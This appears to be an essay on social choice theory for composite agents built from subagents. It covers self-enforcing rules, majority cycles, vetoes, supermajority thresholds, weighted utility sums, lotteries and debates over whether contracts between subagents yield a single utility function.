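A rule can last without an outside enforcer if each party does better by keeping it, given what the others will do. In 1995 the political scientist Randall Calvert defined an institution as a pattern of behaviour that nearly everyone has reason to follow nearly all the time, as long as nearly everyone else does. In Greif and Kingston's example, drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and the written rule matters mainly because it coordinates those expectations. Driving on the left would work equally well, so more than one rule can be self-enforcing in the same situation.

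Weingast applied similar reasoning to constitutions. A ruler has reason to respect limits on his power if enough citizens would resist a violation together, and a constitution can help them agree on what counts as a violation.

A composite's subagents could uphold a rule in the same way. In the pork-barrel example, funding all three projects gives each subagent 1, but any two can get 2 each by cancelling the third's project, leaving the third with −2. Suppose this choice recurs every round, and a rule lets each subagent fund its own project, though any two have enough votes to override it. If nobody keeps the rule after one breach, and a random pair forms the majority in each later round, a subagent can then expect (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 2/3 per round, instead of the 1 it gets under the rule.

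Let d be the weight a subagent gives to the next round compared with the present one. Keeping the rule is worth 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth 2 now and 2/3 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good when

1/(1 − d) ≥ 2 + (2/3) · d/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 3/4. Subagents that care this much about the future keep the rule without any outside enforcer.

The result depends on what happens after the breach. If subagents 1 and 2 could stay together permanently, each would get 2 in every round, and they would break the rule however much they cared about the future. The rule survives because neither can count on being in the next majority. The instability that makes pure majority rule hard to predict can therefore help keep a rule in force.

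A permanent majority can also protect rules that benefit it. Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party did this in the US House. The Democratic members' own rules required them to support the party's choices for Speaker and committee posts, and until shortly before 1993 the penalty for breaking the party's rules was automatic expulsion. An expelled member would lose seniority, the majority's larger share of committee staff, and perhaps the party's nomination at the next election. These benefits work like a bond that members forfeit if they help overturn the House's structure.

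The threat of expulsion is least credible when the rebels are numerous enough to decide the vote, because expelling them would cost the party its majority and the loyal members might prefer to forgive them. Cox and McCubbins answer that the party has a reputation to protect and can punish organisers before a rebellion grows. But they also report that in the twentieth century, up to the time they wrote, no party in Congress had expelled a group that large, and no such group had left its party. That may be because the threat worked or because nobody wanted to rebel, and we can't tell which from the record.

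Cox and McCubbins describe a model by Daniel Diermeier in which committee members invest in expertise only while the House defers to them. If the House overrides a committee once, its members stop investing, and everyone has to make decisions with less information. This may give a House that values the expertise a reason to respect the committee's privileges even when it could gain from overriding one of the committee's bills.

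Self-enforcement often leaves room for small violations. The negotiators in a conference committee, for example, are supposed to reach a compromise between the two chambers' bills. A member can object if the negotiators go outside that range, but a successful objection puts the whole bill at risk. Shepsle says that majorities therefore tend to let violations pass unless they are egregious.

### Fixed and voluntary rules in a composite agent

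Unlike Congress, the designer of a composite agent could have a program outside the subagents' control check each proposal and discard any that break a germaneness rule. The subagents could still want a different rule, but they couldn't vote for one, so Riker's cycle over divisions would not affect what the composite does.

This solution assumes that the subagents can't change the checking program or get around it. A subagent that controls spending, for example, might be able to pay for a project without proposing it. The solution also assumes that the designer has divided the issues well, because the subagents can't correct a bad division. If several designers choose the rules by majority vote, Riker's problem can return among them.

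Rules that the subagents uphold by choice don't need a tamper-proof program, but they require much more of the subagents. The subagents must meet repeatedly, care enough about later rounds, notice violations, agree on what counts as a violation, and have something to withhold from those who break the rule. Subagents in a composite that exists for a single task may not meet again. With no later rounds, d is effectively zero, and any two subagents in the pork-barrel example would break the rule at once.

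Changes to the subagents could also undermine a voluntary rule. Further training might make one of them care less about the future, or align two of them so closely that they always vote together. Either change could give a majority a reason to break a rule it had kept. A fixed rule would stay in force as long as the subagents still could not alter or bypass it, but its outcome might no longer suit them.

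## Vetoes, larger majorities, weighted sums and lotteries

Germaneness rules and gatekeepers keep the majority vote but limit which proposals come to a vote. A composite could instead replace simple majority rule by giving every subagent a veto, requiring more votes for a change, adding up the subagents' utilities, or choosing by lottery.

### A veto for every subagent

Wentworth's committee accepts a change only if no member's utility falls. In his example, an agent chooses pizza toppings. One subagent wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Each gets a utility of 1 if its topping is on the pizza and 0 if it isn't.

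| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A committee with a plain pizza will swap it for any of the others, and a committee with a one-topping pizza will swap it for the one with both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or the reverse, because one subagent would lose its topping. The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it leaves some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. If it were indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, it would trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one with extra mushrooms, but the pepperoni subagent refuses that trade too.

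A committee in which every subagent has a veto can't be money-pumped. A full cycle would leave any subagent that values money with less utility than it started with, so that subagent would have vetoed one of the trades.

The veto also stops the cycle over A, B and C. Each switch makes one subagent worse off, and that subagent can now block it, so the composite keeps whichever alternative it starts with.

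Wentworth also argued the converse, that if an agent has finitely many options and its preferences never run in a circle, some veto committee would make the same choices. To find one, we place the options in a space with one axis per subagent, so that the agent prefers y to x exactly when y is at least as high on every axis and higher on some. The smallest number of axes that works is the order dimension of the agent's preferences. The pizza agent needs two, because a single axis would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom or treat them as equal. An agent that accepts any extra topping but refuses to give one up needs one subagent per topping, so with ten toppings it needs ten subagents to cover 1,024 pizzas. Matching the agent's behavior in this way doesn't show that it really has ten parts.

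The drawback of the veto is that the composite can get stuck almost anywhere. In the spatial example, the three subagents can't unanimously agree to leave any point in the triangle formed by their ideal points, including the corners. Whoever controls the order of offers therefore still has some influence. If nobody sells a pizza with both toppings, a committee that starts with a plain pizza ends up with whichever topping is offered first, although neither subagent can end up worse off than it began.

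A veto also can't settle the choice when the composite can't keep what it has. If the plain pizza is about to disappear and the committee must take pepperoni or mushroom, each subagent objects to the other's choice, so the committee needs another way to choose. The members might do better to take turns, and *Why Not Subagents?* argues that such deals would eventually leave the committee with a single utility function.

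### Larger majorities

A composite could also require more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how many votes are enough. Suppose n subagents choose from a bounded region of m dimensions that includes its boundary and has no holes or dents. Suppose also that their preferences are continuous and convex, so that the outcomes a subagent prefers to any given one also form a region without holes or dents. If a change needs q votes, a core exists for every combination of such preferences exactly when

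q > nm/(m + 1).

For five subagents and two issues, the right-hand side is 10/3, so a change must require four votes. The next table gives the smallest sufficient number of votes in other cases.

| Issues | 3 subagents | 5 subagents | 101 subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 51 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 68 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 81 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 92 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 101 |

We can rewrite nm/(m + 1) as n − n/(m + 1). Once m reaches n − 1, n/(m + 1) is at most 1, so q must be greater than n − 1 and only unanimity is guaranteed to work. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, illustrate this with self-interested people dividing a cake. A division among n people has n − 1 dimensions, because the last share is whatever the others leave. Whatever the division, n − 1 people can gain by taking the share of somebody who has some cake and splitting it among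 themselves.

If five subagents choose among points in a plane and each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point, requiring four votes for any change prevents cycles. Each group of four ideal points encloses a region, and any three of the five regions have at least two ideal points in common. By Helly's theorem, all five regions share some point c. If four subagents prefer y to x, their ideal points lie on y's side of the line halfway between x and y, and so does c. Every change that passes therefore brings the outcome closer to c, so cycles are impossible and no alternative can defeat c.

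With a finite list of T alternatives, Greenberg's condition becomes q > n(T − 1)/T. A consistent subagent can support at most T − 1 of the T steps in a cycle, so if each step needs q votes, a cycle is possible only when Tq is at most n(T − 1). In Leventhall's committee of ten with three proposals, the condition would require seven votes. B would still replace A and C would still replace B, each by seven to three. But A has only six votes against C, so the committee would stop at C.

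This condition also requires unanimity once there are at least as many alternatives as subagents. So for a composite with a few subagents and a thousand possible actions, no rule without a veto provides a general guarantee.

Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much smaller majority is enough if the voters are sufficiently alike. Requiring 64% of the votes eliminates all cycles, however many issues there are, under two assumptions. First, when voters are plotted by their characteristics, such as their ideal points, a straight line or flat surface separates those who prefer one option from those who prefer another. This holds when voters prefer outcomes closer to their ideal points. Second, the density of voters is concave, meaning that between any two voters it never falls below a straight line drawn between the densities at the two ends. This rules out separate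 camps with a gap between them. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite outcome when 64% of the votes are required.

To see where the number comes from, suppose the ideal points of a very large group fill a triangle evenly, and the status quo is their mean. The supporters of any change lie on one side of a line, with the mean on the other side. A line through the mean parallel to one side of the triangle gives the upper limit on their share. It cuts off a smaller triangle two thirds as high, with 4/9 of the area, and leaves 5/9 on the other side, so no proposal can get more than 55.6% of the votes. For m issues, the corresponding limit is 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, as m grows. With ten issues it is 61.4%, while Greenberg's condition requires more than 90.9%.

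The 64% rule can fail when its assumptions don't hold. If the group consists of three equal camps at the corners of a triangle, any two camps have 66.7% of the votes and can replace any outcome. With only three subagents, 64% means two votes, which is the same simple majority that produced the cycle. The result might apply to a composite with hundreds of subagents whose ideal points form a single cloud, but we can infer little from it about a composite with only a few.

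Requiring a larger majority also protects a bad status quo. Suppose five subagents have ideal points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a line. A simple majority would settle at 5, but if a change needs four votes, every outcome from 3 to 7 is stable. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) studies a committee that keeps voting on two alternatives until one gets enough votes, although delay makes its members worse off. Under Kwiek's assumptions, requiring a larger majority makes more extreme voters decisive instead of the median voter.

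### Subagents that leave some options unranked

Majority voting can also become stable without any change to the voting rule, if the subagents themselves have incomplete preferences. Crès and Tvede measure this incompleteness using arrows from the current outcome to every outcome a subagent prefers, and the angle by which those arrows spread around a central direction. If a subagent prefers any outcome closer to its ideal point, its arrows can point in any direction less than 90 degrees from the direction of that point. If every subagent's arrows point less than 45 degrees from some central direction, there is an outcome that no majority would vote to replace, in any number of dimensions. In a plane, any angle below 60 degrees is enough.

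The proof again uses the fact that any two majorities share a member. Two changes that could each win a majority must both appeal to that member, so in a plane their directions are less than 120 degrees apart. Directions that surround a point can't all be within 120 degrees of each other, so the changes that could win never surround the current outcome. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is some outcome from which no change can win.

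Preferences like this arise when subagents are unsure exactly where the options lie and support a change only if it is clearly better. If a subagent ignores any change that brings it less than 13.4% closer to its ideal point, its arrows stay within 60 degrees of the direction to that point. In the spatial example, lines from (2, 1.15) to the three ideal points meet at angles of 120 degrees, so no two such subagents would support the same change from there. The agenda setter's first proposal from (2, 1) would also fail, because it brings subagents 1 and 2 only 2% closer.

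A threshold of 29.3% is enough for any number of issues. A much lower threshold may be enough when there are very many issues and the ideal points lie at random on a sphere. Crès and Tvede's formula for that case gives a threshold of only about 0.5% for 99 subagents.

These results count a subagent that can't compare two options as a vote for the status quo, although Crès and Tvede also give conditions under which abstaining would make no difference. The results don't apply to subagents that can rank every pair of options, like those in the earlier examples. But a subagent that is itself a veto committee would leave some options unranked, and the more its members disagreed, the fewer changes it would support. The drawback is again inertia, since cautious subagents reject small improvements even when all of them would benefit.

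### Adding up utilities

A composite that maximises a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities gives every outcome a single number, so its preferences can't cycle. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a composite's utility function must be a weighted sum of its subagents' utilities, plus a constant, if the composite and its subagents all rank lotteries by expected utility and the composite is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its subagents are.

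The second condition means that the composite's evaluation of a lottery depends only on the subagents' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries half and half gives each subagent the average of its two expected utilities, so the composite must also get the average of its two. The same holds for mixtures in other proportions, so the composite's utility must be a linear function of the subagents' utilities. If the composite must also prefer whatever all its subagents prefer, the weights in this function can all be nonnegative.

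In the cycle over A, B and C, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give A a score of 1.2, B a score of 1.1 and C a score of 0.7. With equal weights the three alternatives tie, so the composite would not pay to switch between them.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of a subagent's utilities by 100 leaves its preferences unchanged but gives it a hundred times as much influence on the sum, so the composite needs some way to compare the subagents' scales. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, discuss the same problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Weighting each theory by its probability can lead to what they call fanaticism, where an unlikely theory dominates because it assigns enormous importance to everything.

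One remedy is to rescale each subagent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. The result then depends on which options are on the list, even when the composite has only two subagents.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 | −30 |
| Subagent 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

If only X, Y and Z are available, the rescaled totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the composite chooses Y. Adding W widens subagent 1's range, so its differences among X, Y and Z shrink after rescaling. The totals for X, Y and Z become 1, 1.4 and 1.75, and the composite switches to Z. An agenda setter could therefore change the decision by adding an option that neither subagent wants. The composite can prevent this by fixing the scales once, but then someone has to choose them.

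Newberry and Ord point out that weighted sums also tend to favour extreme options over compromises. Suppose one option gives two subagents utilities of 10 and 1, another gives them 1 and 10, and a compromise gives each of them 5. One of the extreme options scores at least 5.5 whatever the weights, so the composite never chooses the compromise. A compromise worth 6 to each would win only if the first subagent's weight were between about 0.44 and 0.56.

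Richard Ngo, who helped develop the model of subagents as probability distributions, makes a similar objection using an example about cake. Alice and Bob each value every extra cake as much as the last, and they want to merge into one agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so a tiny bribe could send all of Bob's cake to Alice. They could toss a coin, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a strong reason to break the agreement.

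One reply is that this overstates how much Alice and Bob should mind risk if they value each extra cake as much as the last. Suppose their budget buys ten cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply but only nine for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget gives each an average of 4.75 cakes. Giving everything to the cheaper one gives each an average of 5, so both should agree to it beforehand. If each extra cake mattered less to them than the last, a weighted sum would usually divide the cakes between them anyway.

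Ngo accepted these points but thought the arrangement would be fragile. Alice and Bob would have reason to lie about their costs while bargaining, and whoever learned that no more cake was coming would have reason to defect. The reply seems right about what ideal bargainers would accept in advance. Whether Ngo's worry applies to a composite depends on whether its designer can read the subagents' utilities directly and stop them from leaving.

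### Random ballots

Under a random ballot, each subagent names one option, and the composite carries out the option on a ballot picked at random. In the cycle over A, B and C, each option has a one-third chance of being chosen. No subagent can gain by naming anything but its favourite, unless it has made a deal with the others.

Newberry and Ord recommend a version of this for moral uncertainty. They imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain before they vote, and they expect each option's chance of winning to match its share of the votes.

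The random ballot gives even a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose subagents 1 and 2 get 10 from X, 9 from a compromise D and nothing from Y, while subagent 3 gets 10 from Y, 8 from D and nothing from X. X wins a majority vote, and subagent 3 gets nothing. Under a random ballot without a deal, X has a two-thirds chance of winning, so subagents 1 and 2 expect 6.7 each and subagent 3 expects 3.3. All three do better if they agree to vote for D. But Ngo notes that this bargaining rewards those who start from an extreme position, because the others will concede more to move them.

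Newberry and Ord suggest that delegates should bargain as if a lottery will settle the moral question, but that the option with the most votes should then win. They reject a real lottery because an option that almost every delegate opposes could win it. The proposal works for imaginary delegates because their beliefs can be stipulated. Real subagents that voted together repeatedly would probably notice that the option with the most votes always won.

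Newberry and Ord also admit that their parliament can cycle if it decides between A and B, B and C, and C and A on separate occasions. They call this a major theoretical defect. Considering all the decisions together would remove the cycle, but a parliament that had to plan a whole life at once would give little practical guidance.

Using a real lottery for each decision would only slow a money pump. If the composite holds A and an outsider offers C, two of the three ballots are for C, so the offer succeeds with probability 2/3. An outsider who repeats each offer until it succeeds needs 4.5 offers on average, instead of three, to take the composite around the cycle.

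### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery uses the sizes of the majorities to set the chances. The margin of x over y is the number of subagents that prefer x minus the number that prefer y. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every alternative is at least zero. In the cycle over A, B and C, suppose a lottery picks them with probabilities a, b and c. Its margin against A is 1 when it picks C and −1 when it picks B, so c − b must be at least zero. The conditions for B and C are a − c ≥ 0 and b − a ≥ 0. Together they require a = b = c, so each alternative gets a one-third chance, as in rock, paper, scissors.

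Unequal majorities change the probabilities. In Leventhall's committee, B leads A by four votes, C leads B by four and A leads C by two. The only maximal lottery gives A and C a 40% chance each and B a 20% chance. Each alternative's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. A random ballot would give A and B a 30% chance each and C a 40% chance.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists, and with an odd number of subagents there is only one. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses it with certainty. For the three subagents at 2, 5 and 9 on a line, the maximal lottery always chooses 5, whereas a random ballot chooses each subagent's favourite a third of the time. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* reports simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which maximal lotteries gave a positive chance to fewer than four of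 them on average.

Maximal lotteries also protect the composite from some kinds of manipulation. If two groups of subagents would each choose the same lottery, they also choose it together, so nobody can change the result by splitting up a group that agrees. Adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the other options' chances, and the original and its copies divide its chance as they would in a vote among themselves. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) proved that, for finite groups of voters, no other rule has both properties, given a few technical conditions. One of these is an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, and they found that other rules can qualify when the supply is finite.

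The guarantee concerns expected margins, so a majority could still prefer something else to the lottery. Suppose each subagent in the three-way cycle gets 1.4 from its second choice instead of 1. The equal lottery is then worth about 1.13 to each of them. But subagent 1 gets 2 from A and subagent 3 gets 1.4, so both would vote to replace the lottery with A, and the cycle could start again.

The subagents may also want to vote again after the draw. If the lottery picks A, subagents 2 and 3 would rather have C, and with only two options a maximal lottery is the same as majority rule. An outsider who makes one offer at a time could therefore still run the original money pump. To avoid this, the composite has to vote on the whole list at once and keep to the result. It therefore needs a rule against reopening the decision, and two subagents must not be able to set that rule aside.

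## Is a composite stabilised by rules coherent?

Shepsle and Weingast observed that institutions limit the completeness of the majority relation. Under a germaneness rule, for instance, the subagents in the spatial example never vote between (2, 0) and the package (1.5, 0.8). Each of them can rank the two outcomes, but the composite leaves the pair uncompared. Leaving out comparisons can break a cycle, but it doesn't settle whether the composite is coherent, because people use that word for several properties:

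- A composite is stable at an outcome if nobody both entitled and willing to propose a change can get it passed.
- It is unexploitable if no series of offers that it accepts leaves it with a sure loss.
- It is undominated if it never settles on an outcome when all its subagents prefer another available one.
- It is utility-maximising if a single utility function over outcomes accounts for its choices.

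A dictatorship has all four properties, so having them doesn't show that a composite treats its subagents well. A composite that votes on one issue at a time can be dominated even if it has the other three properties.

### The utility function behind one-issue votes

Suppose the number of subagents is odd, each prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point, and every proposal changes a single issue. Let m_i be the median of the subagents' ideal values on issue i. If a proposal would change that issue from x_i to y_i, a subagent votes for it exactly when y_i is closer than x_i to its own ideal value, because nothing else changes. The supporters are therefore the subagents whose ideal values lie on y_i's side of the midpoint between x_i and y_i. They form a majority exactly when m_i is also on that side, so the proposal passes exactly when it brings the issue closer to m_i.

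Every accepted move therefore raises

U(x) = −Σ (x_i − m_i)²,

and every permitted proposal that would raise U passes. The composite acts as if it were maximising U, one issue at a time. Since U never falls, the composite never returns to an outcome it has left, and an outsider can't run a money pump with one-issue offers. Adding a fee doesn't help him, because subagents that accept a change with a fee would also accept it without one. If jurisdictions allow only some subagents to make proposals, the composite may stop before it reaches the highest value of U, but each move it makes still raises U.

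In the spatial example the medians are (2, 0), so U is the utility function of an imaginary agent with its ideal point there. If each real subagent's utility is minus its squared distance from the outcome, U equals half of subagent 1's utility plus half of subagent 2's, apart from a constant. Subagent 3 has a weight of zero, but it still has some influence because its ideal value on the first issue is the median, which determines how the other two are weighted.

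So whether a composite with a majority cycle has a utility function depends on which choices we want the function to explain. U ranks some pairs that never come to a vote, such as (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.8), differently from the majority, but it explains every choice the composite makes under the rule.

Many other functions fit those choices equally well. We could weight the second issue a hundred times as heavily as the first, and the function would still rise with every accepted move, because no permitted vote trades one issue against the other. So we can't infer from the votes whether the composite would choose (3, 0) or (2, 1) if it had to take one of them. Judging by its accepted moves, its preferences are incomplete in the same way as those of a veto committee with one imaginary member per issue, who cares only about keeping that issue near the median.

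The function also depends on how the composite divides the issues. If the subagents vote on the total and the difference instead of on each task, U peaks at (2, 2), so anyone who can change the division can change what the composite appears to want.

Linked preferences can leave a composite with no utility function over outcomes. The composite that had to decide on a project and a tool cycled through one-issue votes, so no such function can account for its choices. But *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can also depend on an agent's actions and its whole history. Under that definition, even a composite that cycles forever has a utility function, such as one that counts how often it has switched.

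### An equilibrium that every subagent would leave

In the earlier example with three projects, the subagents' ideal points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and one-issue votes lead to (0, 0, 0). All three subagents prefer (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to that outcome. The composite is stable, cannot be exploited through one-issue offers, and acts as if it were maximising U, but it settles on a dominated outcome.

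U is 0 at (0, 0, 0) and −1/3 at the package, so it ranks (0, 0, 0) higher even though every subagent prefers the package. This is worse than leaving the two unranked. If the composite started at the package, three accepted votes would move it to (0, 0, 0).

No weighted sum of the subagents' utilities could lead the composite to (0, 0, 0). If each subagent's utility is minus the squared distance from its ideal point, a weighted sum with weights adding to 1 is highest at the weighted average of the ideal points. The three values in each ideal point add up to 1, so the values in any weighted average do too, but those in (0, 0, 0) add up to 0. With only two issues, if subagents prefer closer outcomes, the median-by-issue outcome lies in the uncovered set, and therefore in the Pareto set, so some weighted sum is highest there.

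Foresight doesn't remove the problem. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* models voters who decide a series of yes-or-no issues in a fixed order, know one another's preferences and work out how every later vote will go. For some combinations of preferences, the winning outcome is worse for everyone than almost any other. Changing the order of the issues can't completely prevent this.

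Groups can be unexploitable yet dominated in other settings too. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, call players jointly coherent if they don't let an outsider use them collectively as a money pump. They proved that a combination of strategies is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a recommendation for each player from a known distribution, and no player expects to gain by ignoring its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. The only correlated equilibrium has both defecting, so mutual defection is the only jointly coherent result, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

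### Letting unanimous packages through

One repair is to keep one-issue votes but allow any package that every subagent supports. The next table shows the result for the three-project example. Each entry is the change in a subagent's utility, again measured as minus its squared distance.

| Change | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | all three |
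| Cut project 1 to zero | −5/9 | +1/9 | +1/9 | 2 and 3 |
| Cut project 2 to zero | +1/9 | −5/9 | +1/9 | 1 and 3 |
| Cut project 3 to zero | +1/9 | +1/9 | −5/9 | 1 and 2 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

After four votes, the composite is back at (0, 0, 0). An outsider who charges each subagent 0.1 per vote collects 1.2 per cycle and can start again. With the exception in place, the composite is no longer stable and no longer has a utility function. In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved that individual rights and unanimity can conflict in a similar way. If two people each have the final say over one pair of options, and the group also follows unanimous preferences, the group's preferences can form a cycle.

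Foresight can stop this pump, but it also prevents the improvement. Suppose the subagents know all four offers in advance and a refusal ends the trading. Subagent 1 can see that if it supports the package, subagents 2 and 3 will cut project 1 and then refuse the next offer, leaving subagent 1 worse off than at the start. So it vetoes the package, and the composite stays at (0, 0, 0).

The composite could instead require unanimity to change any package that passed unanimously. It would then stay at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), because no other outcome is better for everyone. But this rule gives considerable power to whoever proposes the package, since nothing is spent if the others reject it. Subagent 1 could propose (0.57, 0.215, 0.215), which the other two very slightly prefer to (0, 0, 0). Once they accepted it, they couldn't change it without subagent 1's consent.

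### Contracts between subagents with vetoes

A veto committee is unexploitable, but it can end up with a dominated outcome. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that its members would do better to sign contracts, and that these contracts would eventually give the committee a utility function.

Their example uses their own names. John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a trade. The table gives their utilities.

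| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if an agent prefers B to A but can't rank C (here, anchovy) against either. A utility function can't treat the two missing comparisons as ties, because mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same utility as anchovy, and so as each other.

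Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would allow swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David would allow swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they get one offer an evening for 80 evenings. On 20 evenings they hold a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The table shows the average results under three arrangements.

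| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Both give up a veto | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives up a veto, David does so with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

David would reject the simple contract, because he would lose too many anchovy pizzas. Under the randomised contract, the two men draw a random number once, when they sign, to decide whether David gives up his veto. The average number of anchovy pizzas stays at 60, and 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, so both gain.

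If the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair still can't rank anchovy against pepperoni. But it now prefers both to mushroom, so a utility function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same value. The pair therefore has a utility function whichever way the draw goes.

The general argument works the same way. If the agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either, the contract adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common and raising the second makes it less common, so the right balance leaves the frequency of C unchanged. The contract then replaces some of A with B, which every subagent prefers. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have a reason to keep contracting until no strong incompleteness remains, and they show that the remaining preferences fit a utility function.

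The paper presents this as an intuitive argument and leaves a rigorous version to others. It points out that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. That combination makes most sense if a designer or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent beforehand. John and David must also agree on how likely each offer is. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although their different beliefs might allow bets or insurance.

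### Why deals unsettle a majority

Contracts move a veto committee in one direction because each contract has to benefit every member on average. Under majority rule, two subagents can make a deal that harms the third, which is why the vote trades in the pork-barrel example formed a cycle. So the argument for veto committees doesn't show that contracts would give a majority-rule composite a utility function.

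Even a unanimous contract is hard to keep if a majority can overturn it. A veto committee also has an enforcement problem, because David will want his veto back whenever someone offers pepperoni for anchovy. But he can't rewrite the contract without John's consent.

A composite could combine the two procedures by voting on one issue at a time unless all its subagents agree to a binding contract, which they could cancel only unanimously. This would make it a veto committee that falls back on the median-by-issue outcome when the subagents can't agree. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would then apply, implying that the composite would tend towards a single utility function. Jurisdictions and germaneness rules would still affect the result, because they determine what each subagent gets without a contract and therefore how much it can demand.

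### Whether an agent needs to fill its gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way to make decisions with incomplete preferences, which he calls a myopic veto rule. An agent that follows this rule rejects any option that at least one of its utility functions ranks below its current option, whatever offers might come next.

An agent that plans ahead can avoid the dominated outcome without a contract. Suppose it holds a mushroom pizza and knows that if it accepts anchovy, it can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. It can keep mushroom, stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. Since it prefers pepperoni to mushroom, it rules out keeping mushroom. It may choose either of the other plans, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

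If the agent doesn't know that the offer of pepperoni will come, it may keep mushroom and miss out. But Thornley argues that it then doesn't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A designer who foresees the offers could change the agent's preferences, but that doesn't show that an agent will complete its own preferences to avoid dominated choices.

Even a designer doesn't always gain by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A. In the second, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. The agent misses a sure gain if it chooses A in the first situation or B in the second. A short-sighted agent that chooses A with probability p therefore misses a sure gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever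 p is. The designer can reduce that probability only if one situation is more likely than the other.

Wentworth replied that real agents rarely know in advance which trades will be available, and that small examples tend to assume away most of the possible offers. Thornley answered by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. If pepperoni has a 50% chance of being available later, accepting anchovy gives the agent an even chance of ending up with anchovy or pepperoni. An agent that can't rank this lottery against a guaranteed mushroom pizza may choose either.

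One critic thought the agent should still accept anchovy. If the later offer comes, it gets pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, and otherwise it gets anchovy, which it can't rank against mushroom. The suggested principle is to prefer one plan to another if it does better in some circumstances and never does worse, counting outcomes the agent can't rank as no worse. Thornley objected that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Three plans for three equally likely situations show why:

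| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Plan Y | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| Plan Z | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

X does better than Y in situation 1, and the agent can't rank their outcomes in the other two. In the same way, Y does better than Z in situation 3, and Z does better than X in situation 2. An agent following the principle therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although all three plans give each pizza the same one-third chance. This matches the original majority cycle, with situations in place of subagents. Thornley's objection defeats the principle as a general rule, but it leaves open whether a more limited one could support accepting anchovy.

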